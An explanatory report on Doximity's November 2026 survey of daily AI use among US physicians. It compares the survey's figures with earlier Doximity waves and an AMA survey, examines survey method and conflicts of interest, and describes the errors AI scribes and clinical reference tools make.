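# Daily AI use among US physicians: the November 2026 Doximity survey and the evidence around it

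## How doctors use AI and how that use is counted

On 12 November 2026 Doximity, a professional network for US doctors that also sells AI tools, published a survey in which more than half of physicians said they use AI daily in their practice. *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (Vaidya, 2026) reported that many use it to search medical literature and make clinical decisions, though they worry about its accuracy and its effect on trainees.

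Most of the AI that doctors use is built on large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text and then write fluent text. Doctors usually use these models through a product. Doximity counts more than 85% of US physicians among its members, so it can survey many of them. It also sells AI tools to health systems. *Doximity expands clinical AI footprint to more than 190 health systems* (Landi, 2026) reported that the company's number of institutional buyers had grown from 165 in a single quarter. Doximity therefore has a commercial interest in a high daily-use figure, so this section examines what doctors do with these tools and how such figures are produced.

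### Three kinds of tool

An AI scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note, which vendors also call ambient documentation. Older dictation software required the doctor to speak the note into a microphone. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* explains that a scribe works from the conversation itself and the doctor reviews the draft. In a typical routine follow-up, a patient with an irregular heartbeat discusses symptoms and tablets with the doctor, and the software drafts a note for the doctor to correct and sign. In *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, cardiologists who tried a scribe in Epic, a widely used electronic record system, report that eye contact improved immediately because the keyboard was no longer in the way. They also found a Dutch draft in which the stomach drug pantoprazole had become *plantenzorg*, or plant care.

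A clinical reference tool answers medical questions with citations. Doximity has one. OpenEvidence, a widely used rival, is free to verified clinicians because advertising pays for it. In Healthcare Brew's *OpenEvidence offers ‘ChatGPT for doctors’ and learns only from verified medical journals* (2025), anesthesiologist Sanjana Vig says she uses OpenEvidence when a patient has a disease or takes a medication she isn't familiar with.

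General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are not specific to medicine. A doctor might give one the outline of a case and ask for a letter urging an insurer to approve a drug. Travis Zack, chief medical officer of OpenEvidence, which competes with these models, told Healthcare Brew that what such a model produces could come from the *New England Journal of Medicine* or from Reddit. The maker of a reference tool, by contrast, chooses the collection that the tool searches.

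The categories of AI use are starting to overlap. *OpenEvidence* (Martyniuk and McNeil, 2026), a librarians' review of the product of the same name, lists insurance paperwork and patient handouts among the product's functions. Many doctors also mix tools without asking anyone. Offcall, a physician-founded company, polled 1,000 physicians and found OpenEvidence the most used tool, at 45%, ahead of ChatGPT at 16% and the scribe Abridge at 5%, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Most doctors are deep into AI adoption but dissatisfied with employers' approach*. One respondent, who complained that their employer was adopting AI too slowly, was using ChatGPT and OpenEvidence on their own in the meantime.

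### One question through a clinical reference tool

For their review, Martyniuk and McNeil asked OpenEvidence for the cervical screening guidelines for female patients aged 18 to 30. A family doctor might type the same question with a 27-year-old kidney transplant patient in the next room.

The doctor writes in ordinary sentences and can add details of the case, but may leave out an important one. If the doctor doesn't mention that a 27-year-old woman has had a transplant, the tool will answer for an average woman of 27. Guidelines generally recommend more frequent screening for transplant patients because they take drugs that weaken the immune system. The tool may also miss a detail that the doctor did type. OpenEvidence often answers as if the doctor practices in the US, so a doctor in Toronto has to specify Canada to get more relevant guidance.

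Next the software searches a collection of papers and guidelines and pulls out passages. A language model then writes an answer using those passages, rather than its training alone. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. Jack Lindeman of OpenEvidence described his company's version to Healthcare Brew as a search for the relevant guidelines, papers and reviews, with "a layer of conversational fluency" on top.

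The search can fetch the wrong source. Many such systems rank passages by how closely they resemble the question, and a passage can be on the right topic without containing the fact the doctor needs. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) had eighteen medical experts annotate each stage of a typical pipeline. For a question about whether poison ivy is contagious, the search returned passages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy, and one model used them in its answer. Another failure involved a child's case and a version of the pipeline in which the model reasoned about the case before searching. The model first suggested parvovirus, and the search based on that suggestion found no evidence for the correct diagnosis, the tick-borne infection ehrlichiosis.

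For the transplant patient, the equivalent would be a guideline that is out of date or written for the general population. A doctor can't easily tell how likely that is, because outsiders can't see exactly what OpenEvidence searches. Librarians at Quinnipiac University say they don't know whether it searches the full text of papers or only titles and abstracts, or whether its collection includes retracted work.

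Then the model picks among the passages, drafts a summary and attaches references. It can misrepresent a good source. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, GPT-4o's answer gave 400 mg as the safest single dose of ibuprofen, but the study it cited had used that dose to examine how the body handles the drug and had not addressed which dose was safe. The model can also invent references. Some references matched no retrieved passage, and for some of those the checkers could not confirm that the publication existed. When the search missed the evidence for a fact, the models sometimes left that fact out of the answer, even though they had supplied it when working without search.

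These examples come from a research pipeline, and the expert mark-up covered two models that are now old, GPT-4o and the small Llama-3.1-8B. The examples show what can go wrong at each stage, but not how often it goes wrong in the products doctors use in late 2026.

The doctor's last step is to check the sources. OpenEvidence returns a linked reference list and labels some of the entries. OpenEvidence's *Why Was This Source Cited?* explains the labels. "Top Journal" and "New Research" describe where and when a paper appeared, while "Highly Relevant" reflects a rating by the company's own retrieval algorithm. A paper can have all three labels and still fail to support the sentence that cites it, so a proper check means opening the paper, finding the passage and deciding whether it applies to a transplant patient.

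A busy doctor may skip that check, particularly if many earlier answers looked fine. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence shows it is wrong, makes skipping it more dangerous. Omissions are the hardest errors to catch, since an exception left out of the answer has no citation to click on. In the benchmark *First, do NOHARM* (2025), omissions made up more than 80% of severe errors, according to the summary in *No-Harm-Jury* (2026).

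A colleague who repeats the question may also get a different answer. Martyniuk and McNeil ran their screening question twice, four weeks apart, in the tool's long-report mode. The first report had 13 references and the second had 23.

### Paperwork and decisions

Vaidya describes physicians' use of AI as moving beyond administrative tasks towards clinical decision support. Decision support is software that gives a clinician information or recommendations relevant to a patient's diagnosis or treatment. The screening question is an example of this, whereas the insurance letter is an administrative task.

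If a letter to an insurer contains a mistake, the insurer may refuse to cover the drug, and the patient waits while the clinic rewrites the letter. The delay can do harm, sometimes serious harm if the drug is urgent. But other people will read the letter, so there is usually a chance to fix the mistake. A wrong answer about a dose can reach the patient as soon as the doctor believes it. The only safeguard may be the doctor's own knowledge, which is likely to be weakest in the cases where the doctor felt a need to ask.

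AI scribes are hard to classify as either clerical or clinical, because note-taking looks like clerical work but the next doctor will rely partly on the note to treat the patient. *Beyond human ears* describes drafts that record examinations nobody carried out. The cardiologists testing Epic's scribe once caught the line "Advice: continue chemotherapy" in a draft, after a patient had talked about past cancer care. If they had signed it, the record would have shown a heart clinic giving advice about cancer treatment.

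In the pilot study *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 31 physicians rated each error they found from 0 to 5, based on the harm it might do a patient if left uncorrected. A missing allergy would therefore score much higher than a misspelled street name.

The headline figure for daily AI use includes both doctors who have software write up their visits and doctors who ask it how to treat patients.

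### Counting the doctors

In a hypothetical profession of 100 doctors, 60 use AI in their practice. Of those, 42 use it at least once a day, another 12 at least once a week, and 6 less often. Of the 40 who don't use it, 34 would like to.

Now a company invites all 100 doctors to take a survey about AI, and 40 reply. AI users are more interested in the subject, so half of them answer, compared with a quarter of non-users. The replies therefore come from 30 users, 21 of whom use AI daily, and 10 non-users. The maker of one clinical reference tool also checks its records and finds that 35 of the 100 doctors opened the product at least once last month.

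| Possible headline | Doctors counted | Out of | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors who use AI or want to | 94 | all 100 | 94% |
| Adoption rate | 60 | all 100 | 60% |
| Daily or weekly use | 54 | all 100 | 54% |
| Daily-use rate, all doctors | 42 | all 100 | 42% |
| Daily-use rate, AI users only | 42 | 60 users | 70% |
| Adoption rate in the survey | 30 | 40 replies | 75% |
| Daily-use rate in the survey | 21 | 40 replies | 53% |
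| Monthly users of one tool | 35 | all 100 | 35% |

The arithmetic in every row is correct. In a profession where 42% of doctors use AI daily, a press release could accurately report a survey finding that more than half do.

The adoption rate is the share of physicians who use AI in their practice, while the daily-use rate counts only those who use it at least once a day. Pennic (2026), in *Doximity Releases 2026 Report on Physician AI Adoption Across 15 Medical Specialties*, wrote in March that daily usage had jumped from 47% to 63%, but those were Doximity's adoption rates. Hughes (2026), in *Physicians want compensation boost from AI productivity gains*, reported in August that Doximity had found more than 65% of physicians use AI "daily or weekly". That figure includes weekly users, so November's lower daily-use figure of "more than half" does not by itself show that use fell.

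A daily-use rate also depends on whether it counts all physicians or only those who use AI. An earlier Doximity report, which pooled answers from 3,151 physicians, found that 37% of all physicians surveyed used AI at least daily, as did 69% of the AI users among them. The adoption rate was 54%, and 69% of 54% is 37%. Readers can work out any one of these three numbers from the other two, which can help them check whom a headline counts when it doesn't specify.

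All of these figures are self-reported. A doctor answering from memory may call four days a week "daily", or may not think of a feature inside the record system as AI. Usage logs, which record who used a product and when, don't rely on memory. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* describes research on OpenEvidence's logs, in which monthly active users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026.

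That large rise doesn't measure daily use among physicians. The study counted monthly users, who may not use the tool daily, and it included physician assistants and nurse practitioners. One product's logs also miss doctors who use only ChatGPT. Even "daily" can mean different things. The systematic review *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform* includes OpenEvidence's claim that over 40% of US physicians consult its tool daily. If this means that 40% appear in the records on an average day, they may not be the same doctors each day, and the share who use the tool every day would be lower.

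Finally, the physicians who answer these surveys may not represent the profession. A representative survey would normally pick names at random from a list of all practising physicians and follow up with those who don't reply. For the earlier report, Doximity surveyed its own members. They did not need any experience with AI to take part, but Doximity warned that the demographics were "not population‑based" and that the findings might not apply to physicians in general. The American Medical Association, the largest US doctors' organisation, also relied on voluntary participation for its 2026 survey, according to The ASCO Post's *AMA Survey Finds Rapid Growth in Physician AI Adoption*.

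More replies would not solve this. If the invented company invited 100,000 doctors and they answered in the same pattern, it would still get 53%, with a smaller margin of error around the wrong number. The bias could also run the other way, if doctors who dislike AI were the ones eager to respond. The invented survey correctly finds that 70% of AI users are daily users (21 of the 30 who replied), but only because daily and occasional users were equally likely to answer. A real survey company usually has no way of knowing whether they were.

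## What Doximity's November 2026 survey found

More than half of US physicians now use AI in their practice daily, but "few have clear rules for it", according to the headline of Doximity's announcement. Vaidya reported the results the same day. A day later, in *Daily AI Use Exposes Hospital Policy Deficit*, Yesil (2026), a doctor who founded a health AI company, also reported that 81% of doctors say AI helps them learn new clinical information, three in four have caught errors in its output, and 28% report clear policies on AI where they work.

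Those three figures are secondhand and have not been confirmed against Doximity's own release. Yesil's article doesn't name the survey, but the file name of its lead picture repeats the headline of Vaidya's article, so there is little doubt that Yesil meant this survey. The 28% is also consistent with Doximity's "few".

Most of the survey's method is also unconfirmed, including how many physicians answered, when they answered, their specialties, how Doximity recruited them and how it worded the questions. The exact daily-use rate is unconfirmed too, so "more than half" could mean 51% or 59%.

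Doximity may well have recruited members for its November survey the same way it did for its March report. The members it polled for that report came from 15 specialties, according to TechTarget's *Survey*, and did not have to use Doximity's AI tools to take part, according to eMarketer's *Frequency of AI Use in Clinical Practice Among US Physicians* (2026).

### What doctors do and what they think

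Some of the answers describe what doctors do or have experienced, and others are opinions.

| Finding | Share of respondents | Kind of answer | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use AI in practice daily | More than half | Behaviour | Vaidya |
| Use AI to search literature | "Many"; share unconfirmed | Behaviour | Vaidya |
| Use AI in clinical decisions | "Many"; share unconfirmed | Behaviour | Vaidya |
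| Have caught errors in AI output | Three in four | Experience | Yesil |
| Have clear AI policies at work | 28% | Description of the workplace | Yesil |
| AI helps them learn clinical information | 81% | Opinion | Yesil |
| Worry about AI's accuracy | Unconfirmed | Opinion | Vaidya |
| Worry about AI's effect on trainees | Unconfirmed | Opinion | Vaidya |

Yesil combines the first three rows and reports that over half of physicians use AI daily *to review literature and support clinical decisions*. Vaidya reports that more than half use AI daily and that many use it for those purposes. A doctor whose AI scribe drafts notes every day and who uses AI to look up a paper once a month counts as a daily user in Vaidya's account but not in Yesil's. Vaidya's version is safer to rely on because it matches Doximity's headline, which mentions daily use in practice but no particular task.

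It is also unclear how much "clinical decisions" covers. Vaidya treats literature search as an example of everyday clinical decision support, which is reasonable if a doctor is looking up a drug interaction for the patient in the next room. But doctors also search the literature to prepare lectures or study for exams, and those searches don't directly affect any patient's treatment. A question about literature search would therefore count some doctors that a question about decisions for a specific patient would not.

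### Whom the percentages count

The headline figure probably refers to all the physicians surveyed, because Doximity's headline refers to "U.S. physicians", not just those who use AI. The March report also found that 69% of AI users used it daily. If the new figure of a little over half covered only AI users, daily use among them would probably have fallen, which would be odd in a year when, by Vaidya's account, physicians' AI use surged.

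The bases for the 81% and the three in four are harder to work out. Yesil presents both as shares of doctors in general, but a doctor who has never used AI is unlikely to say that it helps them learn, or to have caught it in an error. If both figures cover everyone surveyed, roughly four in five respondents must have used AI. In January 2026 Doximity put adoption at 63%. Adoption may have risen to about 80% by the autumn, or Doximity may have asked only AI users these two questions, in which case the figures describe a smaller and more favourable group.

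In the survey, 81% said AI helps them learn and 75% said they have caught its mistakes. If both figures describe the same group of doctors, whichever group that is, at least 56% of the group must have said both (81 plus 75, minus 100). Most of these doctors would then find AI useful for learning even though they have seen it get things wrong.

Sample size matters most if the daily-use rate is close to half. Suppose 52% of 500 randomly chosen physicians said they used AI daily. The margin of error would be about 4 points, so the true share could easily be below half. With 3,151 physicians, the total in Doximity's March report, the margin would be under 2 points and the headline would still hold, but only narrowly.

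The mix of respondents can also change the result. Doximity's 2026 compensation report found that 66% of physicians used AI daily or weekly, compared with 73% of those in their thirties, according to Becker's ASC's *The uneasy truce between physicians and AI in 2026*. Use was also highest among nonsurgical specialists. A sample with too many young internists and too few older surgeons would therefore overstate use in the profession. But even if everyone in that survey had been in their thirties, the overall share would have risen by only seven points.

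### Errors and learning

The three-in-four figure is the share of doctors who have noticed AI errors, so it doesn't measure how often AI answers are wrong. A doctor who has caught one bad citation in a year of daily use counts the same as one who finds mistakes every morning. The figure also leaves out errors that nobody noticed.

It is also unclear how serious the errors were. They could range from an AI scribe misspelling a drug's name to a reference tool recommending the wrong drug. Knowing which kind of tool produced the errors would help, especially since Doximity competes with some of these tools.

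The 81% figure measures whether doctors feel that they are learning. A doctor who reads a clear answer about an unfamiliar disease can feel that they have learned something even if the answer is wrong or they forget it within a week. To measure learning, researchers would have to test what doctors know, ideally some time after they used the tool and without access to it. If Yesil's figure is right, it still shows that doctors see AI as a source of medical knowledge as well as a way to get through paperwork.

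### Rules at work

Twenty-eight percent of respondents report clear policies. The other 72% could include doctors whose employer has no policy or a confusing one, doctors who never read the policy they were sent, and owners of small practices, who would have to write the rules themselves. Yesil's description of clinicians working "without formal governance" goes further than the figure supports, because a hospital can have a detailed policy that most of its doctors couldn't describe. For a doctor deciding whether to paste a patient's history into ChatGPT, though, such a policy may have much the same practical effect as no policy.

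In Doximity's March report, only 8% of physicians called their institution's AI decision-making process clear and said they understood its policies, while 47% called the process "still evolving". The 8% isn't directly comparable with November's 28%, because the March answer concerned how an institution makes decisions about AI and also required doctors to say they understood the policies. More doctors could agree with the simpler statement that their workplace has clear policies, even if nothing had changed.

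Doximity's headline implies that many doctors use AI daily without clear rules, and the figures support this if both cover all respondents. More than 50% of respondents use AI daily and 28% have clear policies, so more than 22% must use AI daily without clear policies. That is at least 44% of daily users, and the share is probably higher because some doctors with clear policies presumably don't use AI daily.

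### Trainees and patients

Vaidya reports that physicians worry about AI's possible effect on trainees, but elsewhere in the article describes the group as newer employees. These groups differ because trainees in US medicine are mainly medical students, residents (doctors in their first years of supervised practice) and fellows (doctors training in a subspecialty), while newer employees can include specialists who have finished training.

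On this subject, respondents were predicting how AI will affect other people. A senior physician who supervises residents has some basis for a prediction, because they can see whether a resident can explain a treatment plan without looking it up, but a dermatologist in private practice may have no contact with residents. Answers from physicians who teach would therefore be more informative than the overall share, which is unconfirmed. It is also unclear whether any trainees took part.

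There is even less evidence about patients who arrive with a diagnosis from an AI tool. Yesil writes that this is increasingly common and adds to the workload of stretched care teams, but gives no figure and does not attribute the claim to the survey. Doximity may have asked about it. Doctors could reasonably report how often it happens to them, but appointment records would better show whether it makes visits longer. A wrong diagnosis may take up extra time, while a good summary of the patient's symptoms may save some.

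### Doximity's reading of the results

The claim that physicians are moving beyond administrative tasks towards clinical decision support is an interpretation. A single survey can show what doctors use AI for now. To show a change, Doximity would need to have asked a similar group the same question before, or asked doctors to recall how their own use had changed. Doctors could also have added clinical tools while using AI scribes as much as ever, so growth in clinical use would not by itself show a move away from administrative use.

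Doximity has overinterpreted survey answers before. In the March report, 43% of physicians said they were excited about spending more time with each patient, and 41% about improving care. Doximity concluded that physicians see AI as a way to "restore time, focus, and fulfillment". Fewer than half had chosen either option, and the question was about AI's potential, so the answers did not establish that anyone had gained time. Doximity's *2026 AI Report* (2026) also described the profession, whose members are potential customers, in flattering terms as "both pragmatic and optimistic".

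Yesil interprets the November results much more pessimistically than Doximity does, as a "dangerous operational rift" in which individual clinicians become the only safeguard against AI errors. The reported figures do not measure danger to patients. Yesil also points out that surveys of adoption do not prove that AI improves patients' outcomes, which applies equally to Doximity's optimism.

### What Doximity sells

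Doximity, founded in 2010, offers doctors medical news, messaging with colleagues, on-call scheduling, video visits and help with paperwork. It has more recently added AI-powered clinical reference and search. Doctors join for free, and most of the company's revenue comes from drug makers and health systems. The platform is worth more to those customers when doctors spend more time on it. Three days before the survey came out, Landi reported that Doximity expected AI to increase doctors' engagement and bring in new revenue from drug companies.

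Health systems also buy Doximity's AI suite directly, and according to Landi, the company thinks tighter hospital governance of AI helps adoption. A hospital that stops doctors from using whatever AI tools they like has to give them one it approves of, and Doximity wants to supply it.

Doximity competes with specialist companies such as OpenEvidence and with the makers of general-purpose models. Doximity and OpenEvidence sued each other, amid accusations of corporate espionage and harassment. *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle* (Hughes, 2026) reported that they settled in October. Doximity pitches itself as more reliable than the general-purpose models. It has launched DoseCheck, a tool for verifying medication doses, and partnered with UpToDate, a long-established clinical reference work owned by Wolters Kluwer.

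Two weeks before the survey, Doximity released research in which its dose-verification tool outperformed general-purpose models. In *Popular AI models get medication doses wrong, some dangerously*, Hughes (2026) called this the company's latest attempt to stand out as big AI companies move into healthcare.

### Which findings help its sales

Of the survey's findings, the high daily-use rate most clearly helps Doximity. A hospital executive who believes that half the medical staff already use AI every day is more likely to go straight to choosing which product to buy. The 81% figure also helps, because a doctor who sees AI as a way to learn medicine is a likely user of a clinical reference tool.

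The shortage of clear rules, combined with daily use, may be the survey's most useful finding for an AI company. It lets a salesperson tell a hospital that its doctors already use AI without knowing the rules, and that an approved tool would solve the problem. Doximity put these two findings in its headline, though it may have done so because they are the most newsworthy results.

The finding that three in four doctors caught errors helps Doximity promote DoseCheck if they were mostly thinking of ChatGPT, but it is embarrassing if many of them caught mistakes by Doximity's own tool. A breakdown by product would show which is the case, though Doximity would have an obvious reason not to publish an unfavourable one.

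The worry about trainees is the hardest finding for Doximity to use in selling its AI tools. Teaching hospitals are among the largest potential buyers of AI, and a hospital that thinks AI harms its residents' education has a reason to restrict all AI tools, including Doximity's. Doximity deserves some credit for publishing this finding. Publishing the error and policy findings is weaker evidence of candour, because those findings can help it sell its tools.

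### What the conflict of interest changes

Doximity's interest in a high daily-use figure does not show that the figure is wrong, because the company would want to publish it whether or not it was accurate. That interest is a reason to examine the choices that could have raised the figure, chiefly how Doximity selected doctors, how it worded the questions and which answers it published.

If Doximity again surveyed its own members, leaving out non-members could move a result of 50% by no more than 7.5 points in either direction. By Doximity's count, its members include more than 85% of US physicians. If half of them used AI daily, the share for the whole profession would be at least 42.5% even if no non-members did, and at most 57.5% if all non-members did.

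Which members took the survey could matter far more. If Doximity sent its invitations through its app, it would mostly have reached doctors who regularly open the app, and those doctors may be more comfortable with digital tools. Emailing every member would have a milder version of this problem, since some would never open the email.

Wording could have a similar effect. A question that listed the kinds of tool would probably produce a higher figure than one that only asked "Do you use AI in your practice?", and that figure might also be more accurate. Doximity could therefore help most by releasing the questionnaire, along with how many members it invited, how many answered, and how recently each group had used the platform.

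## Doximity's earlier surveys and the size of the 2026 rise

Doximity's earlier surveys suggest that daily AI use among physicians has risen since the previous winter, probably by 4 to 12 percentage points. That is a smaller rise than in 2025, and smaller than Vaidya implied in reporting that physicians' use of AI surged during 2026.

### The two waves in the March report

Doximity surveyed the 3,151 members in its March 2026 report in two waves, one in March and April 2025 and the other from November 2025 to January 2026. It published some results for each wave and others only for the two combined.

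| Measure | Spring 2025 | Winter 2025–26 | Both waves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption rate | 47% | 63% | 54% |
| Use AI for literature search | 22% | 35% | – |
| Use an AI scribe | 20% | 29% | – |
| Daily-use rate, AI users only | 64% | 74% | 69% |
| Daily-use rate, all physicians | about 30% (derived) | about 47% (derived) | 37% |

Doximity did not publish the share of all physicians who used AI daily in either survey, but both shares can be calculated from the figures it did publish. In spring 2025, 47% of physicians used AI and 64% of those users did so daily, which is about 30% of all physicians (0.47 × 0.64). In the winter wave, the share was about 47% (0.63 × 0.74). Rounding in the published percentages could change either result by less than a point.

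Doximity also left out the size of each wave, but it can be estimated from the same percentages. For adoption rates of 47% in the spring and 63% in the winter to average 54%, the winter wave must have supplied about 44% of the answers, or some 1,400 physicians, against 1,750 in the spring. The daily-use rates imply almost the same split. With waves that large, chance alone would be very unlikely to produce a 16-point rise in adoption.

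Doctors who used AI were also using it for more things. Literature search rose from 47% of AI users to 56% (22 out of 47, then 35 out of 63), while AI scribes went from 43% to 46%. This gives some support to the claim that AI is spreading from paperwork into clinical questions. But literature search was already slightly ahead of scribes in spring 2025, and paperwork uses grew too, with more physicians using AI for insurance correspondence and for summarizing long patient records.

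Doximity said in its press release that use had risen in every category it studied, but wrote "nearly every major category" in the report.

AI use had plenty of room to grow. In the two waves combined, 87% of physicians were interested in using AI for literature search and 79% in using it for voice-based documentation, such as scribes. Worry about accuracy did not seem to hold adoption back much. Pediatricians were the most likely to name accuracy and reliability as a concern, at 78%, yet more than half of them used AI.

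### How big the 2026 rise was

The March report gives a daily-use rate of 37%, the only earlier one Doximity published for all physicians. The rise from 37% to "more than half" looks large partly because most of the people behind the 37% answered in spring 2025, about a year and a half before the November survey came out. The winter wave is a much better starting point for measuring the rise.

The exact November figure is unconfirmed, so the table shows three possibilities.

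| If the November 2026 rate was | Rise from 37% (both waves) | Rise from about 47% (winter, derived) |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 14 points | 4 points |
| 55% | 18 points | 8 points |
| 59% | 22 points | 12 points |

The lower rows are less likely, because Doximity would probably have put the result in its headline if it had found that almost three in five doctors used AI every day.

Between the two earlier waves, daily use rose by about 17 points in roughly eight months, or about two points a month. At that pace, it would have reached about two-thirds of physicians by autumn 2026. The November 2026 survey's figure of "more than half" suggests that growth slowed, even using the highest reading in the table.

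Almost all of the rise from 47% to 63% must have happened in 2025, because the last answers came in during January 2026. This is easy to miss because Doximity's charts compare "2025" with "2026", and the text describes the later answers as coming from January 2026, although Doximity had started collecting them the previous November.

"Surged" may be a fairer word for the rise in adoption. If November's 81% for learning covers all respondents, adoption rose by about another 17 points, from 63% to around 80%. Between 64% and 74% of AI users would then have been daily users, which is no higher than in the winter wave and possibly lower. Newcomers may use AI less often than the doctors who took it up early.

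### The August compensation report

Between the winter wave and November, Doximity also reported in its August compensation report that 66% of physicians used AI daily or weekly. Doximity (2026) counted both clinical and administrative work and asked the AI questions in June, according to Becker's ASC Review's *Physician compensation by practice setting*.

eMarketer's *63% of doctors use AI, but adoption drops with age* reports that 98% of the AI users in the winter wave used it at least once a week. This gives a roughly comparable figure of about 62% of all physicians (0.63 × 0.98), so weekly use rose by only about four points in the first half of 2026.

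The comparison is loose, and the true rise could be larger. Of the 15 specialties in the March report, only urology is mainly surgical. The compensation report included a wider range of surgeons, who used AI less. Without surgeons, the June figure would presumably have been higher than 66%.

The rise could also be smaller. Doximity did not report how many physicians answered the AI questions. The figure of nearly 23,000 physicians, often mentioned in news coverage of the compensation report, counts those who supplied pay data in 2025. In June, Doximity also polled just over 600 physicians about overwork. If a similar number answered the AI questions, the margin of error on the 66% would be about four points, as large as the rise.

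A survey for Wolters Kluwer, the owner of UpToDate, also suggests that much of the growth came early. *Clinical AI tool adoption is rapidly growing* reports that the share of doctors using generative AI at work at least weekly rose from 38% in 2025 to 74% in 2026, while the share who never used it fell from 43% to 9%. In the 2026 wave, which Wolters Kluwer's announcement dates to 11–14 March, 52% of doctors used it daily. Eight months later, Doximity announced that more than half of physicians were daily users.

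Wolters Kluwer sells its own AI tools. Only 203 doctors took part in the survey, so the margin of error on the 52% is about seven points, but even the bottom of that range, 45%, is close to Doximity's winter figure.

### Age and specialty

In the March report, AI use fell slowly with age through physicians' fifties and then steeply. Just over 61% of physicians aged 30 and under used AI, compared with 57% of those in their thirties and forties and 55% of those in their fifties. eMarketer gives 46% for physicians in their sixties and 29% for those aged 70 and over.

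eMarketer dates the whole sample to January 2026 and sets these figures beside the winter adoption rate of 63%. They can't all describe the same wave, because no age group reaches 63%. The age figures evidently combine both waves, so they understate how many doctors in each group were using AI by the winter.

The age gap looks wider in the compensation report, where 73% of physicians in their thirties and 52% of those in their sixties used AI at least weekly. That gap is 21 points, compared with 11 between the same age groups in the March report. The gap may have grown, or the reports' different questions and samples may explain the difference. Younger doctors also seem to benefit more from AI. Becker's ASC reported that 26% of those in their thirties said it was reducing their workload, compared with 14% of those in their sixties.

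Differences between specialties were modest. Neurologists had the highest adoption rate, at 64%, followed by gastroenterologists at 61% and internists at 60%. Family medicine and cardiology were both at 58% and oncology at 57%. (The PDF edition, Doximity's *State of AI in Medicine* (2026), has neurology at 61%, level with gastroenterology, so the order at the top isn't worth much.)

How often doctors used AI varied more. Among family doctors who used AI, 88% used it daily and half used it several times a day. Since 58% of family doctors were users, about 51% of all the family doctors surveyed must have used it daily (0.58 × 0.88). Doximity could therefore have announced in March, before the November survey, that more than half of the family doctors it surveyed used AI daily.

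### What could create or hide a trend

A change in the mix of respondents could raise the overall daily-use rate even if no doctor changed their habits. For example, if a fifth of the sample had an average rate of 37% and a later wave replaced them with family doctors at 51%, the overall rate would rise by almost three points. That is far too little to explain the 17-point rise between the two earlier waves, but it could account for most of a four-point rise in 2026.

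The mix of doctors surveyed could also make the rise look smaller than it was. If Doximity added surgeons to the November survey, their lower use would have pulled the result down. For example, if 56% of nonsurgical physicians and 36% of surgeons used AI daily, the result would be 52% in a sample where one in five doctors was a surgeon. The rise since the winter would then look like five points, even though it was nine points among the kinds of doctors in the earlier survey.

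Doximity's press release describes the two earlier waves as "cohorts", and nothing in the report indicates that the same doctors answered twice. If they were different people, the results can't show how many doctors took up AI and how many gave it up. The winter wave may also have reached, by chance, more doctors who already used AI. Doximity wrote cautiously that adoption "appeared to rise markedly".

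Differences in wording can also affect the results. The March report asked about using AI "in your practice", while the compensation report counted "clinical or administrative work". A doctor who uses ChatGPT to write a committee memo might answer no to the first and yes to the second. Doctors can also interpret the same question differently a year later. As makers of record systems build AI into ordinary features, some doctors will start to count those features as AI, and others will stop noticing them.

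Doctors may also have more reason than before to say they use AI. In the compensation report, 67% expected physicians who keep up with AI tools to have a meaningful earnings advantage over the next year. 39% said proficiency with AI was a factor in hiring or promotion in their specialty, although only 15% called it a major or moderate one. Doctors who believe AI skills help their careers may report daily use when they use AI only most days.

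A change in who replies could also make daily use appear to rise. If AI users were more likely than other doctors to reply, by the same amount in every survey, the percentages would all be too high but the trend would be roughly right. The trend becomes misleading when that difference changes. Suppose 450 of 1,000 doctors use AI daily in both years. In the first year, 20% of daily users and 20% of the rest reply, so 90 of the 200 respondents are daily users, or 45%. By the second year, interest in AI has grown, and 26% of daily users reply but still only 20% of the rest. Now 117 of the 227 respondents are daily users, or 52%. A company could accurately report that daily use among its respondents had passed one half, even though daily use among the 1,000 doctors had not changed.

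Doximity warned in its March report, but not in its press release, that its "findings may not be generalizable to the broader physician population". This warning applies to trends too, because two unrepresentative surveys may be unrepresentative in different ways.

Comparing surveys by different companies is riskier still. Offcall polled 1,000 physicians in October, apparently of 2025, and found that 67% used AI daily, according to Fierce Healthcare. Doximity started its winter wave the following month, and its figures work out to 47%. That 20-point gap is larger than the whole rise in daily use that Doximity's surveys suggest for 2026.

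## The American Medical Association's survey and why adoption figures differ

The American Medical Association (AMA) surveyed 1,692 US physicians from 15 January to 2 February 2026, as Doximity was finishing its winter wave. In *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* (2026), the AMA reported that 81% of physicians use AI in their practices, up from 38% in 2023. Doximity's adoption rate was 63%. The AMA's total includes doctors who said they were uncertain which AI uses their practice offered, and they account for half of the 18-point gap.

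The AMA doesn't sell AI tools, so it has less to gain than Doximity from a high adoption figure. However, *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally* (O'Reilly, 2026) discloses that the JAMA Network, which publishes the AMA's journals, signed a content agreement in 2025 with OpenEvidence, which does sell AI tools.

### What the 81% counts

The AMA's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) asked doctors which of 17 listed uses of AI, which the AMA prefers to call "augmented intelligence", they currently incorporate into their practice. They could also answer that they used none of them or were uncertain.

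| Answer | 2023 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named at least one AI use | 38% | 48% | 72% |
| Uncertain which uses their practice offers | Not an option | 18% | 9% |
| No AI use | 62% | 34% | 19% |
| AMA's headline figure | 38% | 66% | 81% |

The AMA labels the 81% figure on its chart "any awareness or use of AI", which is vaguer than the press release. It defines explicit AI use in its methodology notes as naming at least one use, and by that definition its 2026 adoption rate is 72%. A doctor who doesn't know what AI their practice offers may be using some without realizing it, or using none.

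When the AMA asked doctors about administrative AI tools in 2024, 25% were certain they used them, 21% were certain they didn't, and the other 54% weren't sure.

Including the uncertain doctors changes the trend more than the latest figure. The headline series, which includes them, rose by 28 points between 2023 and 2024 and then by 15, so AI adoption seems to be slowing. Among doctors who named a use, the share rose by 10 points and then by 24, so adoption sped up. This pattern fits better with Doximity's surveys, in which most of the growth also came in 2025.

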